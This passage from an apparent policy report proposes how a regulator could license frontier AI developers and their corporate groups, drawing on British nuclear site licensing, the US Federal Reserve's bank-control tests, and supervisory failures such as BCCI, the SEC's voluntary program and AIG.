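A company can control the site without doing all the work itself. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) allows a licensee to fill some of its key safety roles with staff on loan from its parent, or with contractors who train and work under the licensee's rules. But the licensee must know enough to specify outside work, supervise it and judge the result, which the regulator calls being an "intelligent customer." So Pellan Research could buy computing from Pellan Compute, but it could not hand its biological-weapons tests to a consultant and accept a report that nobody at Research understood.

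A British nuclear licensee also needs secure rights to its site. The regulator prefers the licensee to own the land and otherwise usually requires a lease that gives it full access and control. For a power reactor, those rights may have to last several hundred years to cover operation and dismantling. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a right to the weights and computers, with no sister company able to cancel that right.

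British practice falls between licensing the operator alone and adding parent undertakings. The regulator expects the parent to support its subsidiary, but the license conditions bind the subsidiary. In the United States, a parent can make a firmer commitment, though only a financial one. Before a nuclear plant starts operating, the licensee must arrange funds for dismantling it, and a parent company guarantee is one way to do so, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Draft Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 50 Decommissioning*.

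### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A license to possess but not operate works at the Vogtle nuclear plant because a reactor cannot be moved. The plant's units share a 3,169-acre site beside the Savannah River, so the city of Dalton, which owns 1.6%, cannot take its share elsewhere and operate it.

A license to possess model weights but not use them would work badly, because little except Pellan IP's own restraint would stop it from using them. Two terabytes of weights take just under half an hour to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and anyone with the copy and the decryption keys can run the model on rented machines. The regulator should therefore let a company keep a usable copy only if it has to run the model, which would still allow Pellan IP to own the weights without holding the keys.

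Pellan could also move its training by saving a half-finished run, copying it to a data center abroad, and continuing there a few days later. A British nuclear license names both a company and a site, but an AI license should cover the license holder's training wherever the computers are. A list of approved data centers would still help inspectors, as long as training elsewhere did not take the company outside the license.

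Revoking the license is also a weaker remedy for AI. In Britain, if a nuclear site loses its license while it is still dangerous, the former licensee remains responsible for it, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can still issue safety directions. ONR discourages ending a license this way without good reason, because directions give it less control than license conditions. An AI developer that lost its license would still have its model weights, so the statute would need to require the developer to account for every copy and to secure or delete each one under supervision.

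Hadfield's proposed registration scheme would help with the copies that customers use. Their software might check a model's registration on each call, so a suspension could take effect quickly. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that runs a model only for its own use should have to check. The check would probably do little to stop Pellan's researchers from using a suspended model inside the group.

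Roles on an AI license would also go out of date faster than those on a nuclear license. The license for Vogtle's Unit 2 runs until 2049, and the reactor will change little by then. Pellan may reorganize twice before its next model, so the regulator should review the six functions again with each major model.

### Pellan's license

Pellan Research is the natural license holder. It has the researchers, it holds most of the keys, and its chief executive can order a halt. Before issuing the license, though, the regulator should make the group change whatever would prevent Research from meeting the conditions:

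- Pellan IP gives Research an exclusive right to the weights that it cannot cancel, and agrees not to sell them or license them to anyone else.
- Pellan Compute agrees to start a frontier training run only when Research authorizes it, and to stop when Research tells it to.
- Pellan Ireland gives up its keys. It can go on selling access, but Research can withdraw a model everywhere at once.
- Pellan Group undertakes to the regulator that it will not reverse a halt, and that it will not move the researchers or the weights to another company without approval. If Research loses its license, every Pellan company stops training and deploying frontier models.

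The parent also has to promise money. If the license requires 60 safety staff and each costs $500,000 a year, the total is $30 million a year. Pellan Group could put two years' worth, $60 million, in an account that only Research can draw on to pay for those staff. That would be easier to enforce than a general promise of adequate funding.

The parent can keep its investment committee and its right to refuse to pay for a new training run, because refusing does not make anyone less safe. It only has to give up the right to order a run that Research has rejected.

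With these changes, Research can give good answers to all four questions, at least on paper. British nuclear applicants often have to go further and work for a time as if they already held the license. The regulator calls this "shadow working," and the earlier edition of its guide suggests doing it for six to nine months. Pellan could start with a drill. Suppose Research orders a practice halt at 2 p.m. Compute stops the training run within 15 minutes, and American customers lose access by 2:30. The servers in Dublin keep answering requests until the next morning, because an engineer there had kept a spare key in case of an outage. None of the contracts mentioned the key. Pellan Ireland destroys the key, and the regulator repeats the drill before issuing the license.

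Pellan Ireland may have a good reason to keep its own keys. For instance, if it sells the models under its own name, it may be the provider under the EU's AI Act and have its own safety duties. The regulator could then add it to the license with a stated role, under which it may serve only models that Research has released and must withdraw a model within an hour of being told to. It would also have to accept the authority of American courts and appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers.

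A refusal by Pellan Group would be more serious, because Research cannot meet the conditions if its parent insists on keeping the power to reverse a halt. In that case, the regulator should not license Research on its own. It could still put the parent on the license beside Research, make the parent responsible for any decision to restart, and require the parent to employ people competent to make that decision.

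## Testing who controls the developer

A regulator can demand undertakings only from the people and companies it knows have power over the license holder. At Pellan they were easy to find, because the parent owned everything. They are harder to find at a lab like Tarn, where the largest owner has about a quarter of the shares. The regulator needs a test of control to decide which owners to vet before it issues the license, which to supervise afterward, and which must sign undertakings.

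If the test is too narrow, someone who can replace the lab's directors will have no duties to the regulator, but if it is too broad, a pension fund that owns 6% of the lab and never speaks to its managers will have to file reports, and labs will find it harder to raise money. Neither California nor New York defines "control," so they offer little guidance. US banking law has a detailed test, which Congress and the Federal Reserve have been revising since 1956.

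### The three-part test for banks

The Bank Holding Company Act puts companies that control banks under the supervision of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the act contain three tests, and a company has control if it meets any one of them:

- It owns, controls or has the power to vote 25% or more of any class of the other company's voting shares.
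- It controls "in any manner" the election of a majority of the other company's directors or trustees.
- The Fed determines, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that it exercises a controlling influence over the other company's management or policies.

Congress enacted versions of the first two tests in 1956 and added the third in 1970. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) explains that Congress was worried about companies that kept their stakes just too small to meet the first two tests but still directed a bank. A controlling influence can fall short of domination. The Fed has found that an investor can have one even without being able to decide the outcome of a major question, and a federal appeals court held in 1997 that "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank" was enough. More than one company can control the same bank, even if one of them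 has most of the votes.

Suppose every Tarn share carries one vote. Before Tarn goes public, its cloud company has 27% of the votes and therefore controls it under the first test. The founder and the venture fund could together outvote the cloud company, but that doesn't change the result.

The words "any class" make the first test stricter than it looks. Suppose a lab has a small class of shares that votes separately to elect one of nine directors. An investor with 25% of that class controls the lab under the act, although it cannot elect that director alone.

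The Fed also calculates an investor's percentage of a class by shares and by votes, and uses the higher figure. Take a lab with 100 voting shares that all vote together. The founder has ten shares with ten votes each, and the other 90 shares have one vote each, for a total of 190 votes. An investor with 30 of the one-vote shares has 15.8% of the votes but 30% of the shares, so it controls the lab under the act. Yet the founder, with 100 votes, can outvote everyone else combined. Commenters asked the Fed to count only votes, but it kept both measures to prevent evasion. An AI regulator would probably do better to count only votes, as long as it also checked who appoints the board.

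The act presumes that a company does not control another if it holds less than 5% of every class of the other's voting shares. Between 5% and 25%, whether it has control depends on what else connects the two companies.

### What the Fed presumes between 5% and 25%

For decades, investors in this range had to work out the Fed's position from past decisions, policy statements and conversations with its staff. The 2020 rule lists the ties that lead the Fed to presume control. The Fed tolerates fewer of these ties as an investor's share of the votes rises.

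| Tie to the company | 5% to under 10% of votes | 10% to under 15% | 15% to under 25% | 25% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes alone | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough | Control by statute |
| Board seats | 25% or more of the seats, or enough to make or block major decisions | Same | Same, or the chair | Not needed |
| Seats on a committee that can bind the company | No separate limit | More than 25% | More than 25% | Not needed |
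| Rival candidates for the board | No separate limit | Enough to bring the investor's share of seats to 25% | Same | Not needed |
| Shared executives | The chief executive, or any two senior managers | Same | Any one senior manager | Not needed |
| Contractual veto over major decisions | Any | Any | Any | Not needed |
| Business with the company, as a share of its annual revenue or expenses | 10% or more | 5% or more, or any business not on market terms | 2% or more, or any business not on market terms | Not needed |
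| Share of total equity | One third or more | One third or more | One third or more | Not needed |

The equity presumption applies even to an investor with no votes. So do the presumptions for a company that runs another under a management contract and for a company that includes another in its consolidated accounts.

To close some loopholes, the definitions count a board seat as an investor's if it is held by someone the investor nominated, by one of its officers, employees or directors, or generally by anyone who held one of those posts in the past two years. Observers without a vote do not count. An investor can have two seats on a board of nine (22%), but two seats on a board of eight reach the 25% limit.

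The Fed's term for vetoes and similar powers is "limiting contractual right," meaning a right to significantly restrict the company's discretion over its operations or policies. Examples include rights over hiring senior managers, entering new lines of business, spending, borrowing and selling assets. A right to receive ordinary shareholder information or to be consulted from time to time does not count.

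Under the banking test, the investor in the earlier California example would control the lab, because its 30% of the votes is enough by itself. If it held only 6%, its veto over the lab's budget would still create a presumption of control.

The Fed also looks at past control. If a company had control under either of the first two tests at any time in the past two years and still has 15% or more of the votes, the Fed presumes that it still has control, unless an unrelated owner has a majority. When Tarn goes public, the cloud company's stake falls from 27% to 24.3%, just below the statutory line, but for the next two years the Fed would still presume that it controls Tarn.

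ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Issues FAQs on Newly Effective Bank Control Framework Amendments* (2020) reports that the rule took effect on September 30, 2020. There is no sign that the control test was amended in 2025 or 2026. The eCFR's *Bank Holding Companies and Change in Bank Control (Regulation Y)* shows that the control provisions still had the same four sections in July 2026. The Regulation Y changes that the Federal Reserve's *What's New* (2026) lists for November concern stress tests.

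The Fed is reconsidering how to treat passive investors under a separate rule on bank loans to insiders. In the July *Statement on the Proposal to Modernize the Regulation Governing Bank Lending*, Barr (2026) asked for views on asset managers that own stakes in both a bank and its borrowers.

### An investor that sells computing

Suppose Oxley Compute has 12% of a lab's votes and sells it $320 million of computing a year. The lab's annual expenses are $4 billion, so Oxley accounts for 8% of them. The limit for an investor with 12% of the votes is 5%, so the Fed would presume that Oxley controls the lab.

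Oxley could avoid the presumption of control by keeping its sales below $200 million. It could also reduce its stake to 9.9%, where the sales limit is 10% of expenses, and keep selling as much as before. If it had no other ties, it would then be presumed not to have control. If it raised its stake to 16%, even $80 million of sales would trigger the presumption of control.

A percentage of expenses is a rough measure of dependence. If the lab's expenses grow to $8 billion while Oxley's sales to it stay the same, Oxley's share falls to 4% and the presumption disappears. But the lab may still depend on Oxley just as much, for instance if only Oxley has a data center large enough for its next training run. The Fed can still object to a relationship that is hard to replace and necessary for a company's core functions, whatever its share of revenue or expenses.

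The original proposal would also have counted how important the relationship was to the investor. Commenters pointed out that a contract can be vital to the seller without giving it any power over the buyer. The Fed agreed and now looks only at the revenue and expenses of the company that the investor might control.

Many commenters thought the limits were still too low. One suggested replacing 10%, 5% and 2% of revenue or expenses with 50%, 33% and 25%, which would have put Oxley well within the limits. The Fed replied that its limits were reasonable and generally matched its past practice. One reason banking law is strict is that Congress wanted to keep banks separate from commercial companies. An AI regulator has no general reason to keep labs separate from companies that sell computing, so it could set the limits higher and ask instead how long the lab would need to move its work to another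 supplier.

### An investor with 30% of the equity and no votes

Birch Capital has paid $600 million for non-voting preferred stock in another lab. The lab's books show $2 billion of equity, half in preferred stock and half in common stock, so Birch has 30% of the total. That is below one third, and Birch has no votes. If Birch has no other ties to the lab, the Fed would presume that Birch does not control it.

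The next year the lab loses $500 million. The Fed's formula subtracts the loss from the common stock's share of equity, which falls to $500 million, and leaves the preferred stock at $1 billion. Birch now has $600 million of $1.5 billion, or 40%, so it has passed one third without buying anything. The Fed requires a new calculation only when an investor acquires more equity, so the increase has no effect until Birch makes another purchase, however small.

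Commenters warned about this effect on start-ups with accumulated losses. The Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions about Regulation Y* partly addresses this by defining the total so that an investor with less than a third of every class of equity always has less than a third overall. That does not help Birch, which has 60% of the preferred stock.

The Fed counts equity without votes because companies listen to their large shareholders, partly because they may need more money from them and partly because a large sale of shares would look bad. Birch may well have more influence over a lab that has lost $500 million and needs new funding. But that influence would come from the lab's need for cash, which the formula does not measure. A lab with the same losses and two eager new investors could ignore Birch.

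Now suppose Birch also has a contractual right to approve the lab's budget and supplies half its computing. Neither fact creates a presumption of control, though both look like strong evidence of it, because the Fed's presumptions about vetoes and business dealings apply only to investors with at least 5% of a class of voting shares. The Fed could still treat the arrangement as a management contract if it gave Birch enough say over the lab's core decisions. It could also find control from the facts as a whole, but it generally does not expect to do so where no presumption applies.

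The 5% condition makes sense in banking because lenders routinely put restrictions in loan agreements and the Fed does not want to supervise every lender. It leaves a large gap for AI because a cloud company can fund a lab through non-voting shares and computing contracts. An AI regulator could keep the condition for ordinary financial restrictions and drop it for rights over training, releases and halts.

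### Non-voting and convertible shares

Under the Fed's rule, a share counts as non-voting, whatever it is called, only if its holder has no vote on who sits on the board. Any other votes it carries must be of the kind the law customarily gives to protect a class of shares, such as a vote on issuing new shares that rank ahead of it. The investment must also be essentially passive.

If a holder can convert a non-voting share into a voting one, the Fed generally treats the share as already converted. Suppose a lab has 80 million voting shares. An investor owns 5 million of them, or 6.25%, and also has preferred stock that it can convert into between 12 million and 20 million more, depending on the price in the next funding round. The Fed assumes the investor will get the full 20 million, and it ignores other investors' conversion rights unless everyone has to convert together. It therefore counts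 the investor as holding 25 million of 100 million shares, or 25%, which is enough to control the lab before converting anything.

Commenters wanted the Fed to ignore options that an investor could not exercise within 60 days or that would lose money at the current share price. The Fed refused, partly because a change in the share price could then give an investor control of a bank before the investor had a chance to seek approval.

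The Fed's concern about convertible stock is older than the 2020 rule. The Federal Reserve's *Board Rulings and Staff Opinions Interpreting Regulation Y* describes a 1984 case involving preferred stock convertible into 18% of a bank holding company's votes. The holder argued that the stock was not immediately convertible, because the holder first had to comply with the law. Fed staff rejected the argument because the ability to convert already allowed the holder, who also chaired the board, to put significant pressure on the company. The case arose under a companion law, the Change in Bank Control Act.

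An investor can avoid this treatment by accepting stock that it can never convert into voting stock itself. The stock may become voting stock only after the investor transfers it in a widespread public distribution, in pieces that each carry less than 2% of any voting class, back to the company that issued it, or to a buyer that already has a majority. The investor can then recover the full value of its stake without getting the votes or choosing who gets a large block of them. An AI regulator could require the same terms from a large investor that says it only wants a financial return.

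Agreements between shareholders can also add to a stake. If a founder with 20% of the votes promises to support the board candidates of an investor with 9%, the investor controls 29%. Some ordinary arrangements are exempt, such as a right to be offered the founder's shares before anyone else.

### Trusts and founders

The Bank Holding Company Act regulates companies that control banks. It defines companies to include corporations (including nonprofit ones), partnerships and business trusts. Other trusts also count unless their terms require them to end within 25 years, or within 21 years and 10 months of the death of people who were alive when the trust took effect.

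Suppose a trust owns no shares in a lab but has the right to appoint three of the lab's five directors. If the trust can last forever, it is a company and controls the lab under the second test. If it must end after 20 years and is not a business trust, it is not a company and the act does not apply to it, even though it has the same power over the board for those 20 years.

The time limit probably suits families that hold bank shares in trust for their children. It would work poorly for trusts that govern AI labs, because AI can change a great deal in 20 years. An AI law should cover every trust that can choose directors, however long it lasts.

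The regulator would also have to check who can replace the trustees and whether a trustee can vote the shares alone. Under the change-in-control rules, Fed staff treat a person who has an unrestricted right to replace a trustee as acting together with the trust, but a right to remove a trustee only for fraud is not enough. When deciding whether a trustee is responsible for how bank shares are voted, the staff consider whether the trustee can vote them alone. A company that needs a co-trustee's agreement for every vote does not have sole authority over the shares.

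A larger omission is that the act's test covers only companies, so a founder who personally holds 60% of a bank's votes is not a bank holding company. A similar law for savings associations does count individuals as controllers. The Change in Bank Control Act also covers individuals and often requires them to notify the Fed before they acquire 10% of the votes.

That notice is a one-time filing, whereas becoming a bank holding company brings continuing supervision. An AI regulator could copy this distinction by vetting anyone who acquires 10% of a lab's votes but supervising only those who have control. Both rules would cover founders.

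### How an investor rebuts a presumption

A company that meets either the 25% threshold or the majority-of-directors test has control by statute. An investor can rebut only the presumptions that support a finding of controlling influence.

The Fed begins by sending the investor a preliminary determination and a statement of the facts. The investor normally has 30 days to respond. It can submit a plan to end the relationship, apply for approval to keep it, or contest the determination in writing and ask for a hearing. If it does not respond, it loses the right to a hearing and to present more evidence. The Fed must order a hearing if the investor contests the determination and important facts are in dispute.

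Oxley might produce a contract that lets the lab leave on 90 days' notice, bids from two other suppliers, and records showing that Oxley has never influenced a board decision. The Federal Rules of Evidence would govern the presumption at the hearing. In a civil case, they normally require Oxley to produce evidence against the presumption, but not to prove that it lacks control. If the Fed still found a controlling influence, it could order Oxley either to end the relationship or to apply to keep it.

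Before the new rule, the law firm Goodwin (2019) noted that formal control hearings were rare because investors usually arranged their deals to avoid the presumptions or consulted Fed staff first. So in practice, investors treat a rebuttable presumption much like a fixed limit.

Investors have also reassured the Federal Reserve by promising to stay passive. The Fed recounts that in 1991 it allowed an investment firm's partnerships to buy preferred stock and warrants convertible into about 16% of a bank holding company's votes. The firm promised not to take board seats, share officers or start new business with the banks. If it broke these promises, the Fed could order it to sell its stake within six months. Since 2020, the Fed has not expected to ask for its standard passivity promises in ordinary cases.

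Such promises need to cover more at AI labs, because investors often supply computing as well as money. Oxley could promise not to reduce the lab's computing in retaliation for a delayed release. The regulator would need some way to detect a breach, such as requiring the lab to report any reduction within a day.

### The 24.9% stake

The usual objection to numerical limits is that investors will stop just short of them. A company with 25% of a bank's votes has control, while one with 24.9% may not, even though it has almost as much power. Judging each case on its facts avoids that problem but makes the outcome hard to predict. Randal Quarles, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, described the Fed's earlier approach as the product of a "Delphic and hermetic process," according to Manatt's *Passive-Aggressive*.

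The Fed combined the two. An investor can hold 24.9%, but it then faces the strictest limits on its other ties to the lab. If the lab has nine directors, the investor can have two board seats but not the chair. None of the investor's employees or directors can be a senior manager of the lab. If the lab has $4 billion in annual expenses, the investor must keep its sales to the lab below $80 million a year. It also cannot have a veto over major decisions. Even if the investor stays within every limit, the Fed can still find control from other facts.

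This works well against investors who want 24.9% and a long list of special rights, but it does less to address the power of the votes themselves. If only 60% of a lab's votes are cast in an election, an investor with 24.9% of the total casts 41.5% of them. The same stake gives much less control if one founder holds a majority of the votes.

The Federal Reserve considered separate rules for widely held companies and for those with a majority owner, but decided they would add too much complexity. Under separate rules, an investor could also have become a presumed controller just because other shareholders sold. Some commenters objected to the rule because they feared it would give companies more influence over banks without supervision.

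Complexity is a bigger problem for the Fed than it would be for an AI regulator. There were about 3,000 small bank holding companies alone in 2019, whereas a frontier AI regulator might have a dozen license holders, few enough to examine each lab's shareholders, voting turnout and contracts individually. It should still publish presumptions about control, so that a young lab can negotiate with investors without first hiring a former official to predict the regulator's decision. It could also promise a binding answer within, say, 45 days of receiving all the contracts.

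### Accounting control and power over safety

US accounting rules have their own test of control. A parent must consolidate a subsidiary, or add the subsidiary's accounts to its own, when it has a controlling financial interest, which usually means a majority of the votes. A company without a majority may also have to consolidate another if it has power over the activities that most affect the other company's economic performance and enough at stake in its profits or losses.

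The Fed presumes control whenever one company consolidates another in its financial statements. Commenters objected that accounting bodies write their rules for other purposes and can change them without asking the Fed. The Fed kept the presumption because consolidation without a majority still requires substantial power over the other company. It declined to presume control when a company uses the equity method, a way of accounting for large minority stakes. Commenters had said that this presumption would in practice move the threshold for control to 20% of the votes.

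An AI regulator can use consolidated accounts to find a group's subsidiaries quickly. The accounts are good evidence that someone has control, but a lab's absence from them is poor evidence that someone lacks it. The trust that appoints three of a lab's five directors would probably not consolidate the lab, because it has no share in the lab's profits or losses, yet it can replace the people who decide whether to halt a release. The cloud company with 24.3% of Tarn might not consolidate Tarn either, even if Tarn could not train a model without it.

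A regulator concerned with losses has good reason to care who would bear them, but one concerned with safety decisions needs to know who can make or reverse those decisions, including people with no money at stake. The banking test is therefore the better starting point, particularly its second part, which covers anyone who chooses the directors, even if they have no ownership stake.

The third part needs the most adjustment. An AI regulator should presume control when anyone, with or without votes, can order a training run, force a release or reverse a halt. It should be more lenient about a right to block a run or a release, although the Fed's rule treats a veto as a sign of control however its holder uses it. If Birch refuses to fund a new model, the immediate effect is that the lab doesn't train it. But Birch could offer its consent in exchange for an earlier launch or a smaller safety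 budget, so the regulator should still read the contract and ask for the correspondence from the last time Birch refused.

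## Supervising the parent: the bank holding company model

Pellan Group gave its undertakings because the regulator would not have licensed Pellan Research without them. A company that controls a US bank instead has duties to the Federal Reserve that are set by law, not negotiated, and last for as long as it has control. This is consolidated supervision, meaning oversight of a parent and all its subsidiaries as one organization, in addition to oversight of the licensed company.

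### A bank and its parent

The bank holds the charter, which is its license, and takes the insured deposits. A company that controls the bank is a bank holding company. It needs the Fed's approval and accepts Fed oversight of the whole group. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Holding Companies* (2024), such companies controlled 87% of American banks at the end of 2023. Most are small and simple, but in 2017 one of the 50 largest had 1,258 subsidiaries.

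The rules for the parent are much lighter than those for the bank. The Fed tries to prevent a group's other businesses from weakening the bank, or from taking advantage of the deposit insurance and emergency Fed loans that protect it. It does not try to make those businesses as safe as a bank.

Bank holding companies first became common as a way around legal restrictions on banks. In the early 20th century, banks could open few branches and could not operate across state lines, but a holding company could own many banks in several states. It could also own nonfinancial businesses, which a bank could not. The Fed began asking for legislation in 1927, and Congress passed the Bank Holding Company Act in 1956.

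### What the Fed can require

Suppose a company called Alder Group wants to buy a bank. The Fed considers Alder's finances, managers and prospects, its record of combating money laundering, and the effects on competition, local communities and financial stability. It also considers whether Alder will keep supplying the information that supervisors need. The Fed can therefore stop a group that is too opaque to supervise from buying a bank.

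After approval, Alder files regular reports on the parent, the nonbank subsidiaries and the group as a whole. Fed examiners inspect and rate the group. In groups with more than $100 billion in assets, they rate capital planning, access to cash, and governance and controls. They don't examine the parent of a simple group with less than $3 billion in assets if the bank's own rating is satisfactory.

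Alder must also be a "source of strength" for its bank, able to give it financial help when it is in distress. The Fed put this duty in its regulations in 1983 but had trouble enforcing it until Congress wrote it into statute in 2010. If a bank is short of capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and its parent can rescue it but does not, the Fed will take enforcement action. The bank also can't pay dividends to its parent without approval while it is short of capital.

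The Fed used this duty against the parent of Silvergate Bank in 2023. On March 8 the parent announced that the bank would close voluntarily and repay its depositors in full. On June 1 the Fed announced an order that required the parent to put depositors first and conserve cash, and barred it from paying shareholders. That was twelve weeks after the parent announced the closure, which was soon enough for an orderly closure but would be far too late for a dangerous AI model.

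Evidence on whether the duty works is mixed. The Congressional Research Service cites a study by Adam Ashcraft which found that the duty made banks less likely to become distressed. Distressed banks with holding companies were also more likely to receive new capital and recover. But Adam Levitin found that the duty did little to increase what the deposit insurer recovered from large banks that failed in the financial crisis. Both findings may be right, because a healthy parent can help its bank through a bad year but has little to give when the whole group is failing. Both studies concern the period before the 2010 statute, and by December 2024 the Fed had not written the detailed rules that Congress required.

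### Limits on dealings with affiliates

The strictest numerical limits apply to dealings between a bank and the rest of its group. Section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, caps a bank's loans to any one affiliate, together with its guarantees, asset purchases and similar transactions, at 10% of the bank's capital. The cap for all affiliates combined is 20%.

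Suppose Alder Bank has $10 billion of capital. It can lend up to $1 billion to its sister company Alder Leasing. If it lends that full amount and another $700 million to Alder Securities, it can lend only $300 million more to the rest of the group. Each loan also needs collateral worth between 100% and 130% of the loan, depending on the type of collateral. If Alder Leasing borrows $500 million against an office building, the building must be worth at least $650 million.

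Two other provisions make the limits harder to avoid. If Alder Bank lends to an outsider that passes the money to Alder Leasing, the loan counts as one to Alder Leasing. The bank also can't buy an affiliate's bad loans unless it made an independent credit evaluation and then agreed to buy them before the affiliate acquired them. A companion section requires the bank to deal with affiliates on market terms.

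Congress introduced these restrictions in the 1930s because banks had been setting up affiliates to do business that was off limits to banks, and then lending to them cheaply. In the 2008 crisis, the Fed repeatedly waived the limits so that banks could finance affiliated securities firms, money market funds and car companies. It wanted to prevent failures that might have damaged the whole economy, but the waivers lifted the limits just when affiliates most needed the banks' money. Congress has since made waivers harder to get. The Fed can now exempt transactions by regulation only if the deposit insurer does not object within 60 days.

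The Fed also limits what Alder can own. A bank holding company generally may not run a nonfinancial business, though it may own up to 5% of one. It may own companies whose work is closely related to banking and, if it meets higher standards, securities firms and insurers. The Fed can fine a parent, order it to stop a practice, or make it sell a subsidiary that seriously threatens the bank.

### How the Fed works with other regulators

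The Fed is only one of Alder's regulators. A Treasury bureau might supervise Alder Bank, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would supervise Alder Securities, and state officials would supervise an insurance company. The Fed directly supervises the parent and any nonbank subsidiary that has no regulator of its own, such as Alder Leasing. For the other subsidiaries, the Fed must rely on their regulators' examination reports where possible, though it can examine a subsidiary itself to find out whether that company endangers the bank.

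The Fed looks at the whole group because trouble in one company can spread to the others, and because large groups manage their businesses without much regard to which company does what. An examiner who sees only Alder Bank may miss a risk that Alder's managers handle from the parent's head office.

When regulators share the work, companies avoid duplicate examinations, but each regulator still puts the company it supervises first. If Alder Bank needs rescuing, a state insurance regulator can stop Alder's insurer from sending money when doing so would seriously weaken the insurer. The parent may therefore have much less money to give the bank than the group's accounts suggest.

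### BCCI

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which regulators closed in July 1991, had arranged its companies so that no supervisor was responsible for the whole. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a 1992 US Senate report, explains how. The holding company and one of its main banks had Luxembourg charters, another main bank had a Cayman Islands charter, and the managers worked in London. Luxembourg did not supervise the group because BCCI did no banking there. The Caymans did not regulate the banks they licensed, and the Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank. One auditor handled the Luxembourg side and another the Cayman side.

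Supervisors from several countries formed a joint committee in 1988, but none of them gained authority over the whole group.

BCCI also secretly gained control of an American bank. In 1981 the Fed approved a group of Middle Eastern investors as buyers of Financial General Bankshares, after the investors and their lawyers falsely said that BCCI was neither financing nor directing the purchase. The Fed already had substantial circumstantial evidence of BCCI's involvement. The Fed had also agreed that BCCI could advise the investors, which gave BCCI a cover story for its dealings with the bank. An approval process is weak if the regulator accepts the applicant's word about who is behind the application.

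In spring 1990 BCCI's auditors told the Bank of England about large losses and evidence of fraud. The Bank of England tried to prevent BCCI's collapse, and allowed it to move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, where American and British investigators could not reach them. The Senate report accuses the Bank of England of agreeing to keep the problems secret. Lord Justice Bingham's official inquiry in Britain found mistakes and some deficient supervision but no bad faith or cover-up, according to a government statement in Hansard (1992).

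A year after the closure, the Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) required every international banking group to have a home supervisor able to oversee the whole group. That supervisor should verify the group's worldwide information itself and be able to prevent corporate structures that hinder supervision. A country could refuse entry to a group without such a supervisor. The committee has since replaced these standards.

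### The SEC's voluntary program

In 2004 the SEC offered to supervise the parent companies of large investment banks. Five firms that had no other supervisor for the whole group volunteered: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Joining let their brokerage subsidiaries use a more favorable method of calculating capital, and it avoided restrictions that the European Union would otherwise have placed on their European business.

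By late September 2008, JPMorgan Chase had bought Bear Stearns in an emergency sale, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a takeover, and the other two were becoming bank holding companies. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) concluded that the program had failed in its mission at Bear Stearns. SEC staff had known that the firm held too many mortgage securities, borrowed heavily and managed its mortgage risks poorly, but made no effort to limit its mortgage holdings or borrowing. The audit did not try to determine whether better supervision would have saved the firm.

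Bear Stearns met the program's capital and liquidity requirements and collapsed anyway, so the requirements may have been too weak. The program was also thinly staffed. A team of three monitored each firm, and seven inspectors covered all five. The SEC admitted four of the five firms before finishing its inspections.

SEC chairman Christopher Cox blamed the program's design. "Voluntary regulation does not work," he said in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), because firms could leave whenever they liked and no agency had specific legal authority over their parents. According to ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector*, the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission was more critical of the SEC, finding that it could have required more capital and stopped risky practices at these firms. The audit supports both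 explanations. Firms that could leave the program were hard to pressure, but there is little sign that SEC staff tried.

### AIG

The insurer American International Group (AIG) had a group supervisor with legal powers, but one badly matched to the group. AIG opened a small thrift, or savings bank, in 2000, which made the parent a thrift holding company under the federal Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). New York's insurance superintendent argued in *New York Insurance Chief Dinallo’s U.S. Senate Testimony on AIG* (Dinallo, 2009) that AIG had in effect been able to choose its main regulator.

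The thrift held $1.1 billion of the group's $1 trillion in assets, about 0.1%. Most of the trouble came from other parts of the group. AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary that no state regulated, had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if loans or bonds go bad. By the end of 2005 it had about $80 billion of these commitments, and the parent had guaranteed all of them. When the housing market fell, the subsidiary's customers demanded collateral that AIG could not provide. In September 2008 the government began rescuing AIG, eventually committing up to $182.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*.

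Finn (2010), an OTS regional director, gave the agency's side in *Statement of Michael E. Finn*. He said Congress had designed the OTS's powers to protect thrifts, not their parents or the economy. AIG's thrift had never done business with Financial Products. Regulators in more than 100 countries supervised parts of AIG, and companies with other supervisors accounted for about 85% of the group. The OTS met with the most important of these regulators every year from 2006 and lowered AIG's rating in March 2008.

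The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the OTS lacked the capability to supervise a group like AIG and did not understand that its job included supervising Financial Products, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported. Finn testified that the OTS could examine the parent and its subsidiaries, which largely supports this finding. The OTS also knew about the contracts but misjudged them. C.K. Lee, who ran the team responsible, said in ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?* that "we missed the impact" of the collateral terms and had thought the swaps were fairly benign.

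AIG's regulated insurance companies also contributed to the crisis. They had lent out securities for cash and invested much of it in mortgage securities that later fell in value. A supervisor who looked only for unregulated subsidiaries would have missed this.

When the government took its stake of about 80% in AIG, the company legally stopped being a thrift holding company, so the OTS's supervision of the parent ended. *AIG Remains in TARP*, a report on the rescue, says that AIG's financial business outside insurance then had no consolidated banking regulator for more than two years. An AI law should keep a parent's duties in force until the regulator releases the parent from them, even if its ownership changes.

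### Failures under the Fed

The Fed had the powers the SEC lacked and experience with large groups, but some of the banks it supervised still failed or needed rescue. Citigroup, whose group supervisor was the Fed, needed government support in 2008. The inquiry commission wrote that regulators before the crisis "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it," and cited the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as one example.

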